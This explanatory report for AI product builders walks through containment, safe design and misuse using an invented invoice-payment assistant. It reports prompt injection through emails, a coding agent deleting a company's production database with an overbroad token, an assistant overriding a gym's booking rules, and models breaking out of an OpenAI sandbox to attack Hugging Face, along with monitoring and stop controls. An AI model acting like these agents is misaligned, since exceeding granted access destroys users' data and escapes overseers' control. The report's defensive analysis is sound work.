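# Safety-by-design questions for AI product builders: containment, foreseeable misuse and self-imposed limits

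## The four questions and the product used as an example

Safety by design is the practice of dealing with a product's hazards while its makers can still change its structure, rather than after release. For products that use artificial intelligence (AI), four questions cover much of the ground, and a company can put them to itself before launch:

1. Can the company contain the system, meaning limit what it can reach, stop it, undo its effects and withdraw it?
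2. Is the system safe by design, meaning that its structure removes or reduces the hazard before anyone adds guards or warnings?
3. How could other people abuse it?
4. Which limits would the company want on itself if it could not rely on its own future judgement or motives?

Containment is a term from technology policy, where it usually refers to whether governments and companies can keep control of a whole technology as it spreads. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses it this way. For a single product, the question is narrower and easier to answer.

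"Safe by design" is a term from safety engineering, which studies how accidents arise in complex machinery and how to prevent them through design. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the field's lessons to AI but cautions that the old methods do not transfer easily, because AI systems are so flexible and fail in such varied ways. The methods may be most useful for showing when an AI system is a bad idea in the first place.

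The question about abuse comes from computer security, where specialists assume that somebody will attack. Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), an opinion piece by a technology industry veteran, argues that practices such as least privilege (giving each person or program only the access its task needs) remain essential for AI. The question also covers foreseeable misuse, use outside the stated purpose that a careful builder could predict from ordinary human behaviour.

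The self-distrust question comes from constitutional thought. People who write constitutions divide and limit power because they cannot know who will hold it later. A company has a similar reason to limit itself, since in two years it may have a new owner or be nearly out of money.

No single document appears to set out all four of this report's questions. The closest official list is in the US General Services Administration's *AI Guide for Government*, which describes its questions as "not official standards or policy". They cover whether AI is the best solution, who is responsible for noticing and correcting a fault, what harm the system could do and how the team will monitor the results. The list doesn't cover attackers or limits a team might want to place on itself. The agency considers it too late to start asking such questions when a complex system is nearly ready for production, and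 that advice applies to all four questions in this report. Many builders seem to start late. In IT Brew's *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said that recent incidents suggest access control and other basic protections were an afterthought to many people building AI.

### Product builders and model developers

A product builder is a person or company that makes an AI product for users, usually on a model that someone else supplies. The company that trains the model is the model developer. Builders typically rent access to the model. Their software sends text to the developer's servers, which return the model's output as text. Some companies do both jobs, but a small firm that sells an AI tool to dentists or accountants is almost always only a builder.

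The developer decides what goes into training, which requests the model should refuse and who may access it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how a developer can deal with misuse at this level. The developer tests the model on tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Poor performance is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If the model has the capability, the developer needs protections and a reasoned argument that they are enough.

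The builder of an AI product decides most of what its users encounter. Google advises companies that add generative AI to their applications to write their own policies on what the product may produce, add safeguards that reject unacceptable inputs and outputs, test the whole system and secure it against attack. The model's developer could not write those policies for everyone. In Google's example, a product that suggests family activities might ban violent content, while one that summarises science fiction stories might have to allow it. *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products*, from the newsletter decadeseven, compares such choices with a carmaker's choices about brakes and airbags. It adds choices about what the AI can do without human approval, which users it can reach, and what happens when a problem keeps coming back.

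The builder cannot retrain the model, so the product inherits the model's weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that cyber agencies from five countries issued jointly, gives the example of an assistant that monitors email. An attacker hides instructions in a phishing message, and the model follows them and downloads malware. The builder did not create that weakness but made this attack possible by connecting the model to a mailbox.

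The builder also cannot rely very heavily on the developer's tests. Developers often publish a model card, which describes the model's intended use and summarises its evaluations, and a builder should read it. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which AI systems with tools complied with harmful requests more often than the same models did as chatbots. A good result for the chatbot is therefore weaker evidence about the product than one would hope. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so the developer could also miss a dangerous capability.

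### Why an agent's mistakes cost more than a chatbot's

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI system that also takes actions through software tools, such as sending mail or paying bills. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), from the government of New South Wales, notes that some agents follow rules and can take few actions, while others plan and choose tools independently. With either kind, the person's job changes from doing the task to managing the software that does it.

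The builder's software gives the model a list of tools and the details each one needs, such as an account number, an amount and a reference for a payment. When the model's output matches the agreed format, the software carries it out as a command, using whatever access rights the software has. Suppose an invoice is for $1,840 and the model writes $18,400. In a chatbot's answer, the reader would have a chance to catch the error, but a payment command would send $18,400 from the account. Permissions matter as much as accuracy because the same error would move no money if the program could only read bank statements.

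Sometimes the wrong text comes from someone else. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence in an incoming email can work as an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for the condition that makes both errors and injections damaging. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces it to tools that do more than the task needs, permissions broader than it needs, and too much freedom to act without a person's approval.

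An older edition of the same entry, OWASP's *LLM08*, gives the example of a personal assistant that needs to read a user's mail but has a mail tool that can also send it. A malicious email tricks the model into sending spam from the user's address. Any of three changes would have prevented this: a tool that can only read, a login that the mail service restricts to reading, or a rule that the user must review every draft and press "send". A cap on messages per hour would have reduced the damage but not prevented the attack.

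Practitioners now take excessive agency more seriously. It rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) says the new edition uses research from thousands of real incidents, but the ranking is partly a matter of opinion and does not measure harm.

Published accounts of two incidents from 2026 mention no attacker. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. Workday's *Trust Engineering as a New Discipline for Builders*, a software vendor's account, describes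 a far more damaging incident, in which a coding agent hit a login problem during a routine task at the company PocketOS. The agent found an access token with much wider rights than the task required, and deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. In advice that applies to both incidents, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and a partner in the joint guidance, advises against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

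### The invoice assistant

The invoice assistant, its builder, its clients and every figure in its description are invented. The assistant is the worked example for all four questions.

The builder is a company of nine people that rents its model from a large developer. Its product is an assistant that reads the email of 500 small firms, drafts replies and pays the firms' invoices through a bank connection. The firms have between 4 and 30 employees and include plumbing businesses, dental practices and design studios. In most of them, the only users are the owner and a part-time bookkeeper. The assistant also affects people who never signed up for it, including suppliers waiting for their money, customers who write in, and employees whose messages sit in the same mailbox.

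The data is whatever a small firm keeps in its email, often going back ten years. This includes invoices and contracts, but also payslips, sick notes, bank details and password reset messages.

The assistant can read every message and attachment, and can save drafts, which someone at the firm then sends. Through the bank connection, it can see the balance, add a new payee and pay from the firm's current account. In the first design, the connection accepts any payee and any sum up to the balance. The owner grants all these permissions once, at sign-up.

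An average client receives 60 invoices a month of about $500 each and keeps about $40,000 in the account. Across 500 clients, the assistant pays 30,000 invoices a month, worth $15 million, and has access to $20 million in their accounts. The builder charges each client $90 a month, so its monthly revenue is $45,000, less than 1/300 of the amount the assistant pays out.

The company has enough cash for eight months, and its investors will put in more only if it reaches 2,000 clients. A rival has announced a similar product. Clients bought the assistant to save time, and they complain about every extra click. Large model developers face the same commercial pressure, though they are better able to resist it than a company of nine people. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes how each week of delay gives their rivals a chance to win over customers,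 investors and researchers.

### From a principle to a launch gate

Advice about safety comes in forms that differ in how much they demand. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in a television interview, as decadeseven reports, "If the product is not safe, just don't release it." That is a principle. Few people would dispute it, and it gives no help in finding out whether a product is safe. The Hill's *Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece from 2022, moves a step closer to practice. It proposes putting the question "Is it safe?" to AI, as people do with electricity and cars, and doing the research wherever nobody knows the answer. A design question is narrower still and concerns one part of one product. Here is a single matter, payments by the invoice assistant, in four forms:

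| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Principle | The assistant should pay only what the client owes and wants to pay. |
| Design question | How could money reach an account that the client did not mean to pay, and what would stop it? |
| Checklist item | A person at the client firm must confirm each new payee before the first payment. Tested: yes or no, by whom, on what date. |
| Launch gate | No client gets the product until a tester from outside the payments team has attempted 200 payments to unconfirmed payees and the software has blocked all 200. |

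The principle is so broad that almost any design satisfies it. The design question is open-ended, so a good team may find answers that nobody had written down, such as a criminal who takes over a real supplier's mailbox and announces new bank details, but a tired team may find nothing. The checklist item is quick to complete and leaves a record, but it covers only what its author foresaw. The builder can go ahead regardless of all three. Only the gate can stop the launch, and only if the person in charge of it has the authority to say no.

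A review without the authority to stop a release can look to outsiders much like one that has it. Rodriguez says testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its model Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. If that is accurate, the tests informed OpenAI's decision, but passing them was not a condition of release.

Principles have been far more common than checklists. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) collected 121 attempts to put AI principles into practice, from documents published between 2016 and 2022. Only 6 were checklists. Another 61 were guidelines, laws, standards or governance schemes, which the paper classes as more abstract. The count is old and doesn't measure quality, but it fits the paper's finding that principles are hard to implement because they are abstract and depend on context.

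### Process measures and outcome measures

A builder that has adopted a checklist or a gate will want to know whether it helps. A process measure records whether someone did a step, such as the share of the invoice assistant's new payees that a person confirmed before the first payment. An outcome measure records whether harm fell, which for this product means tracking the money that clients lose to wrong payments.

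A high process score does not always mean fewer losses. A bookkeeper who confirms forty payees in two minutes gets a perfect process score and catches nothing. Losses can also fall for reasons unrelated to the step, such as fraudsters moving on to other targets, so an outcome measure needs a comparison with firms that did not take the step.

Outcome measures also take a long time to show an improvement when harm is rare. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is paid to the wrong account. At 30,000 invoices a month, that is three wrong payments a month. If a new confirmation step halved the rate, the builder would need about eight months of records from before the change and eight months from after it to have an even chance of telling the improvement from luck, and the company will run out of cash before then. Process measures are available the same week, which largely explains why companies report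 them. But a study of checklists that counts completed forms has not yet shown that anyone is safer.

GSA's list includes a question on whether someone is responsible for making sure that every step is "not just done, but done correctly", and a separate group of questions on monitoring outcomes. Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work*, an opinion piece from September 2026, calls on AI companies to provide verifiable evidence that their safety controls work. It cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and applies it to AI models that learn to collect a reward in ways their makers did not intend. Staff whose manager counts completed forms may likewise try to raise the count instead of doing the work well.

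## Can the system be contained?

"Containment" can mean limiting the spread of a whole technology or limiting what a single product can do. A company of nine people has almost no influence over the spread of AI, but it can do a lot to prevent its own software from emptying a client's bank account.

### Containing a technology

Suleyman uses a wider meaning of containment, which Rowe (2025) quotes in *FROM THE PAGE* from his book *The Coming Wave*: the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether people are still developing them or already using them. Sometimes that includes preventing a technology from spreading. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the same book, Suleyman (2023) says this requires technical, social and legal mechanisms that work together at every level. He reserves sealing a technology off completely for extreme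 cases, such as pathogens and rogue malware. In other cases, he means guardrails strong enough to stop a runaway catastrophe.

He offers nine questions for judging how hard a technology will be to contain. The examples in the table are mostly his.

| Question | What makes containment harder |
|---|---|
| Is the technology general-purpose or specific? | Many uses. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while a computer has countless. |
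| Is it moving from atoms to bits? | Less physical material, because digital technologies change faster and are harder to control. |
| Are price and complexity falling, and how fast? | A steep fall, as with transistors but not fighter jets. |
| Are viable alternatives ready? | No safe substitute. Governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer ones existed. |
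| Does it allow asymmetric impact? | Small actors can harm large ones, as a drone swarm can harm a conventional army. |
| Does it have autonomous characteristics? | It learns or operates without human oversight. |
| Does it give a large geopolitical advantage? | A big advantage, which states are reluctant to give up. Chemical weapons offer little. |
| Does it favour offence or defence? | Offence, as with the V-2 missile. Radar favoured defence. |
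| Do resources or engineering constrain it? | Few constraints. AI chips need specialised materials and skills, which helps for now. |

AI does badly on most of these questions. It is general-purpose and digital, and Suleyman thinks the advantage of leading in it is enormous. The questions can also guide development towards narrower systems, defensive uses and designs that need a person. But they have no passing score, so they can't be used to determine when a technology is contained well enough. Two of them, on generality and autonomy, also apply to single products. The builder of the invoice assistant can list everything its product needs to do, but the builder of a general office agent could not.

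Suleyman admits that, given the incentives driving technology forward, "containment is not, on the face of it, possible". He then says that it must be possible, for everyone's sake, but this states a need without giving any reason to think that anyone can meet it. He argues for pessimism in more detail, saying that countries want to lead in AI while they regulate it, and that regulation does not stop accidents or determined criminals. His case for carrying on is that laws such as the European Union's AI Act are at least a start.

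This position is reasonable if containment comes in degrees, as his talk of guardrails implies. It fits less well with his claim that, without containment, every discussion of a technology's benefits or ethical failings is "inconsequential". Partial control may still leave plenty worth discussing. For a single product the dilemma mostly goes away, because the builder can find out before launch whether containment works.

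### Four tests for one product

A builder can test a product's containment in four ways.

For the test of limited reach, the builder lists every account, file and person that the system can affect, then works out the damage if the system used all of that access wrongly. The list has to come from the system's access rights, because telling the model never to pay strangers does not limit its reach if the bank connection will accept any payee.

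To test whether the system can be stopped, the builder measures the time from the start of a fault to the last harmful action. That includes the time someone takes to notice the fault and the time they take to decide to stop the system, both of which can be far longer than the halt itself. In a fair trial, a colleague would start a fault on a test account without warning the people on duty. The stop control also has to work from outside the system, and the system should halt if the control breaks.

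Some actions are easier to undo than others. A user can delete a saved draft but can't unsend an email or make a leaked payslip secret again. When an action is irreversible, a builder can often delay it so that there is time to cancel. If the invoice assistant holds each payment for 24 hours, the client has a day to cancel a wrong one, though this helps only if someone checks the queue.

The withdrawal test is whether the builder can take the product out of use everywhere. To withdraw the invoice assistant, its builder would have to close the bank connections of all 500 firms, delete the stored mail and tell each client which invoices remain unpaid.

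Published model weights fail the withdrawal test. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine a model's output, and some developers let anyone download them. People who have the file can run the model on their own computers, train away its safeguards and pass on copies. If the developer later discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old one. Publishing weights also has benefits, including outside scrutiny and independence from a single supplier. A product built on such a model can still pass the test if the builder runs the model on its own servers, because the builder can then switch the product off.

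A developer that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model, but not copies that others have trained on its outputs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how someone can use a model's outputs, without permission, to train a second model with similar abilities and none of the safeguards. The hidden reasoning a model generates before answering is especially valuable for this. In an internal test, attempts to extract that reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. The test covers only the extraction of hidden reasoning, but a model's visible answers can also be used for training. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in preventing copying.

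### What the invoice assistant could lose

Exposure is the largest loss a system could cause before someone stops it. Suppose a fault makes the invoice assistant pay the wrong accounts at its top speed of 40 payments a minute. Each payment is for $800, and someone notices and stops it after 15 minutes:

40 payments × $800 × 15 minutes = $480,000

That is more than ten months of the builder's revenue, and the builder has cash for eight.

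In the first design, the assistant uses one credential, a secret key that proves to the bank that the software may act, for all 500 firms. The obvious repair, a cap of $2,000 a day on payments from each firm's account, would not reduce the loss in the worst case, where the assistant makes 600 payments totaling $480,000 in 15 minutes. Spread over 500 firms, that is one or two payments each, or $1,600 at most from any one account, so no firm reaches its cap. Together, the caps would allow $1 million a day.

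The builder could instead give each firm its own credential and set no cap. A fault in one firm's assistant could then reach only that firm's money. An average client could lose at most the $40,000 it keeps in its account. But a dental practice that has just borrowed $500,000 for new equipment could lose the whole $480,000, so the exposure, meaning the largest possible loss, has not fallen.

With separate credentials and a cap, it falls to $2,000. (With payments of exactly $800, two would go through and the bank would refuse the third, for a loss of $1,600.)

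| Design | What ends the loss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One credential for all firms, no cap | Someone notices | $480,000 |
| One credential, $2,000 daily cap per firm | Someone notices | $480,000 |
| A credential for each firm, no cap | Someone notices, or the account is empty | $480,000 |
| A credential for each firm and the cap | The cap | $2,000 |

The last figure depends on the fault staying inside one firm. If the builder keeps all 500 credentials in one file, a thief who copies the file gets the same access as if all the firms shared one credential. A bad software update could also make all 500 assistants fail together. Even if each stayed within its own cap, the loss after 15 minutes would again be $480,000.

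The builder can limit that loss inexpensively too. It can send each update to ten clients first, which limits the loss to $20,000, and it can cap the rate of payments across all clients. The assistant normally pays 30,000 invoices a month, or about three a minute in working hours, and a ceiling of six a minute would cut the 15-minute loss to $72,000. The bank's systems or separate software have to enforce all these limits, because a limit that exists only in the model's instructions can fail along with the model.

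### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 shows how the four tests apply to a real product. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab. Both accounts agree that a coding agent deleted the live database without being asked, using an access token it had found. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The accounts disagree about the token and the backups, and each company had a reason to stress the other's mistakes.

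Both accounts describe a failure to limit access, since a token meant for managing domain names could delete a company's records. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a trade-press report that follows Crane's account, says that PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains and that Railway gave every such token full powers. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer narrower tokens, but this one had the widest access available and the sign-up process did not make the right choice obvious.

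The deletion took nine seconds by the founder's account, too fast for anyone to stop it by hand. The agent had been instructed, according to the same report, never to run destructive commands without the user's approval, but nothing in the software enforced that instruction. "Guardrails are etiquette, and access control is law," as Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, put it in TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*.

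Crane later asked the agent why it had done this. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* quotes the agent's reply, which included the line "I guessed instead of verifying." The reply is weak evidence about the cause because the model generated it afterwards in answer to a leading question, but the press treated it as a confession.

Railway's 48-hour window for undoing a database deletion covered deletions made through its website, but not the same command sent directly by a program. Crane said that the backups were gone too, and according to the trade-press report, the newest usable copy was three months old. PocketOS began rebuilding its customers' reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

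Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing the recovery, and describes it as apparently complete. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to commands from programs. Incident lists can mislead readers about the outcome. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry with AI-generated text, records significant data loss but not the recovery.

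PocketOS still should not count as having passed the undo test, because it got its data back through an effort that its host, Railway, does not promise to everyone. In *Database Recovery*, a thread on Railway's support forum, persone950 asked for help with another deleted database, and the company's support bot answered that Railway does not recover data lost through users' own actions.

Withdrawal was probably easy. PocketOS could cancel the token and stop using the agent, and neither account reports any trouble with this, but by then it made no difference to the data.

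### Why OpenAI stopped relying on sandboxes alone

Unlike PocketOS, which had left a powerful token within an agent's reach, OpenAI had tried to confine its agents to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program away from everything outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew OpenAI's models were responsible. The breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences.

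Commentators disagreed about what had failed. Olson, in the opinion piece *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard*, argues that a sandbox is software and can contain bugs like any other, while the models inside are getting better at finding them. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, told TechTarget that the incident did not challenge the idea of sandboxing. In his view, the sandbox had a hole and nobody appeared to be watching the system. The two views are compatible. If holes are likely, someone has to watch the system, and it needs other limits that still hold when the sandbox fails.

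OpenAI reached much the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the incident showed "we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models." The company now describes four layers of protection:

- alignment, meaning training that makes a model more likely to act as its developer intends;
- sandboxing;
- safeguards that block particular actions;
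- monitoring, which looks for signs of trouble in a model's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI changes which safeguards it relies on as a model moves towards release. During training it is least sure of the model's alignment, so it relies on sandboxing and monitoring, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models attack the sandbox. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report, when employees start using a model, they can give it access to the internet, the company's chat system and its code. At that stage OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring.

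This matters to product builders because their products come at the end of that sequence. The invoice assistant needs access to the client's mailbox and bank account to do its job, so the builder can't seal it off from them. The builder can't retrain the model either, so the remaining options are to limit the assistant's permissions, block particular actions, and monitor what it does.

OpenAI has published figures on how quickly it can notice and stop a problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the July incident with its newer monitoring. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it already understood, which made a good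 result more likely. A better test came in September, when a model in training reached the internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Even so, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room itself goes down, which is the right way for a stop control to fail.

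Of these delays, the wait for an alert matters most for the invoice assistant. In the runaway case, the assistant pays out $32,000 a minute, so a 30-minute wait for an alert would let through $960,000, while a 35-second halt would let through about $19,000 more. Most of the loss comes before anyone knows to press a stop button, though builders tend to think of stopping as a matter of having one.

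All of these figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders have reason to want them checked. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit by California against the company, in which the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The article also says that METR, which evaluates AI models, will assess OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company.

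### Stop controls in products on the market

A stop control is one of the easiest protections for a builder to provide, yet some widely used products have no documented one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a survey of AI agents, covers 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty of them had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others ran autonomously and had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.

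A documented control may still be crude. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. For the invoice assistant, that would mean halting payments for 500 firms because one firm's assistant had gone wrong. Staff might reasonably hesitate to do that, and delay is expensive at $32,000 a minute. A builder should be able to stop either one client's assistant or all of them.

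The survey found gaps in other parts of containment. Only 9 of the 30 products had a documented sandbox or similar isolation. For 12, the survey found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Two browser agents, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had begun.

Staufer and colleagues based these counts on public material and did not test the products, so some of the four may have a stop control that their makers never described, and some of the 20 may have one that works badly. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies made substantive comments. The survey also left out specialised products such as the invoice assistant. A small builder's product could be better contained because it does less, or worse contained because fewer people have examined it.

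For a client, an undocumented stop control is little better than a missing one. An owner who sees wrong payments leaving the account will not have time to ask the builder how to stop them.

### What limits cost

The main objection to containment is that people buy agents to save work, and every limit takes away some of that benefit. Containment can also be expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Tighter security in its research systems also caused significant costs and delays. This evidence comes from a laboratory trying to contain some of the most capable models, so it is a poor guide to what a payment cap would cost a small firm, but it does show that containment adds expense even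 for a company with enormous resources.

The drawbacks of a limit depend on whether it interferes with ordinary work. PocketOS wanted its token only for managing domain names, so restricting the token to that task would not have hindered its work. Railway's 48-hour delay causes customers little inconvenience, since few people need a database deleted immediately. In both cases the harmful action was far outside normal use, so a limit could block it with almost no effect on ordinary work.

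The $2,000 cap is a harder case. An average client of the invoice assistant pays 60 invoices a month at $500 each, or about $1,400 per working day. A client that pays its bills as they arrive would seldom notice the cap. But many small firms pay everything on the last day of the month. Such a client would need to send $30,000 that day, and the cap would block 56 of its 60 invoices. A builder that ignored this would soon lose customers, or would quietly raise the cap to $30,000 for everyone and lose most of the protection.

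The builder could let the owner lift the cap for a day after seeing the total and the list of payees. The firm's exposure on that day rises to the sum the owner approves, so the builder should report it as $30,000 on those days and $2,000 on the rest. This keeps the limit usable, but containment then depends heavily on a person's approval.

### Do people read what they approve?

A person who sees the same request many times a day may stop reading it. This approval fatigue is a risk for any design in which a click is the last defence. For example, a bookkeeper who confirms forty payees in two minutes spends an average of three seconds on each.

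There is little evidence on how common this is among users of AI agents. One reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article on PocketOS claimed, anecdotally, that a new generation of programmers sets agents to confirm everything automatically. Staufer and colleagues offer firmer evidence about design, reporting that HubSpot's Breeze asks for approval by default but that agents that start automatically can run without it. This suggests that people want to be rid of the requests, but it does not measure how often they approve a bad one. The objection is still plausible, and a builder would be unwise to wait for better data before designing around it.

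The simplest remedy is to ask the owner less often. An owner who has to approve every invoice gets 60 requests a month, nearly all for payments that are fine. If the assistant asks only about new payees and days over the cap, and an ordinary client has three new payees and two such days a month, the owner gets five requests, each about something unusual. Some products already work this way. Staufer and colleagues found that four browser agents ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as payments and logins, while three agents for programmers ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. A programmer may run hundreds of commands in a day, so requests to approve them are the most likely to go unread.

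It also helps to make pausing the default when staff are inattentive. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If someone is tired or away from their desk, the result is then a delay rather than a breach. The invoice assistant could likewise pause whenever payments run well above their usual rate, and restart only after someone at the builder has recorded a reason.

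Neither remedy makes a careless approval safe. The builder should therefore calculate the exposure assuming the owner approves everything, and limit how much the owner can approve with a click. For payments above that limit, the client can log in to the bank and pay without the assistant.

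## What makes a system safe by design?

A system is safe by design only if the hazard itself has been removed or reduced. A cap on payments limits how much a faulty invoice assistant can lose, but the assistant can still pay a stranger. Safety engineers prefer to start by asking whether a machine needs the dangerous part at all. If it does, they guard that part and warn users about any remaining danger.

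### Remove, guard, warn

In the late 1970s Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". It was a response to a 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. Kletz argued that engineers should try to eliminate a hazardous material, or keep less of it, before relying on safety systems and procedures to control it. Engineers came to call this approach inherently safer design.

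The disaster at Bhopal shows what he meant. In 1984 methyl isocyanate leaked from a pesticide plant in the Indian city and killed thousands of people. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* explains that the chemical was an intermediate, made on the way to the finished product, and that the plant could have used it as fast as it made it. A broken pipe would then have leaked a few kilograms at worst, compared with about a hundred tons from the storage tank. Within a year, many companies had cut or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates.

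A smaller stock can still leak, so the usual term is "safer" rather than "safe". Alfred Nobel made a similar improvement in 1867 when he absorbed nitroglycerine in an inert material to make dynamite, which is easier to handle but still explodes. The alternative is to leave the hazard in place and add protection. Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, calls this "bolt-on" protection and warns that it "can and does fail".

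Machinery designers follow a similar order. ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, has three steps, which Keyence's *3-step Method* lists by priority: inherently safe design, then safeguarding, then information for use. For a machine with rollers, a designer could make the gap between them too narrow for a finger, put a cage over it, or print a warning on the side. An earlier edition of the standard (ISO, 2003) based the order on experience that protection built into the machine is likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed safeguards "may fail or be violated" and users may not follow instructions. ISO's draft of a new edition keeps the three steps.

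The European Commission's *Article 9*, an official copy of the EU AI Act's risk management rule, follows almost the same order. In the table, "deployers" are organisations that use an AI system.

| Step | ISO 12100 | AI Act, Article 9(5) | New payees in the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or reduce | Inherently safe design | Eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible | The assistant cannot add a payee |
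| Guard | Safeguarding | Where appropriate, control the risks that design cannot eliminate | A filter checks each new payee |
| Warn | Information for use | Inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them | A notice tells users to check each new payee |

The Act allows some risk to remain if it is "judged to be acceptable". Lawmakers softened an earlier draft that required builders to reduce risks as far as possible. The final rules apply only to high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring but probably not the invoice assistant. The EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

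### The order applied to the invoice assistant

Suppose criminals send a total of 200 fake invoices a month to the assistant's 500 clients, each for $500 and from a payee the client has never paid. With no protection, the assistant would pay out $100,000 a month. A filter that recognises 95% of the fakes would let ten through, at a cost of $5,000. A notice would probably help less, since it works only on people who read it and then check the invoice.

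To remove the hazard, the builder needs a bank connection that cannot add or change payees. The owner adds each new supplier on the bank's own website, and the assistant can pay nobody else. If the connection allowed changes to existing payees, a criminal who took over a supplier's mailbox could send new bank details and redirect the payments. Instructing the model not to add or change payees would not remove the hazard. Neither would asking a person to approve each new payee, since one careless click would still add a criminal's account.

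Removing the permission makes more work for the owner. If a client has three new payees a month and each takes three minutes to enter, the owner spends nine minutes a month on them. The filter takes none of the owner's time, but it lets through losses that average $10 per client. Many owners would choose the filter on those figures, but the average holds only if criminals don't adapt. A criminal who finds a fake that fools the filter can send it to all 500 clients and collect $250,000. Removing the permission stays just as effective as criminals get better.

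Some of the hazard has also moved to the owner, who may type a criminal's account number into the bank's website. The owner may at least know whether the firm ordered anything from that supplier. The builder should still keep the filter and the notice, and show their results before the owner enters the details.

Kletz's slogan applies almost word for word to the mailbox. In the first design, the assistant can read everything in it. If clients forwarded invoices to a separate address, the assistant would never have the other messages and so could not leak them. But it could not draft replies to customers either, which is a large part of what the builder sells. A builder can easily remove a power that its product doesn't need, but the decision is much harder when customers are paying for the hazardous part.

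### Programmes for builders

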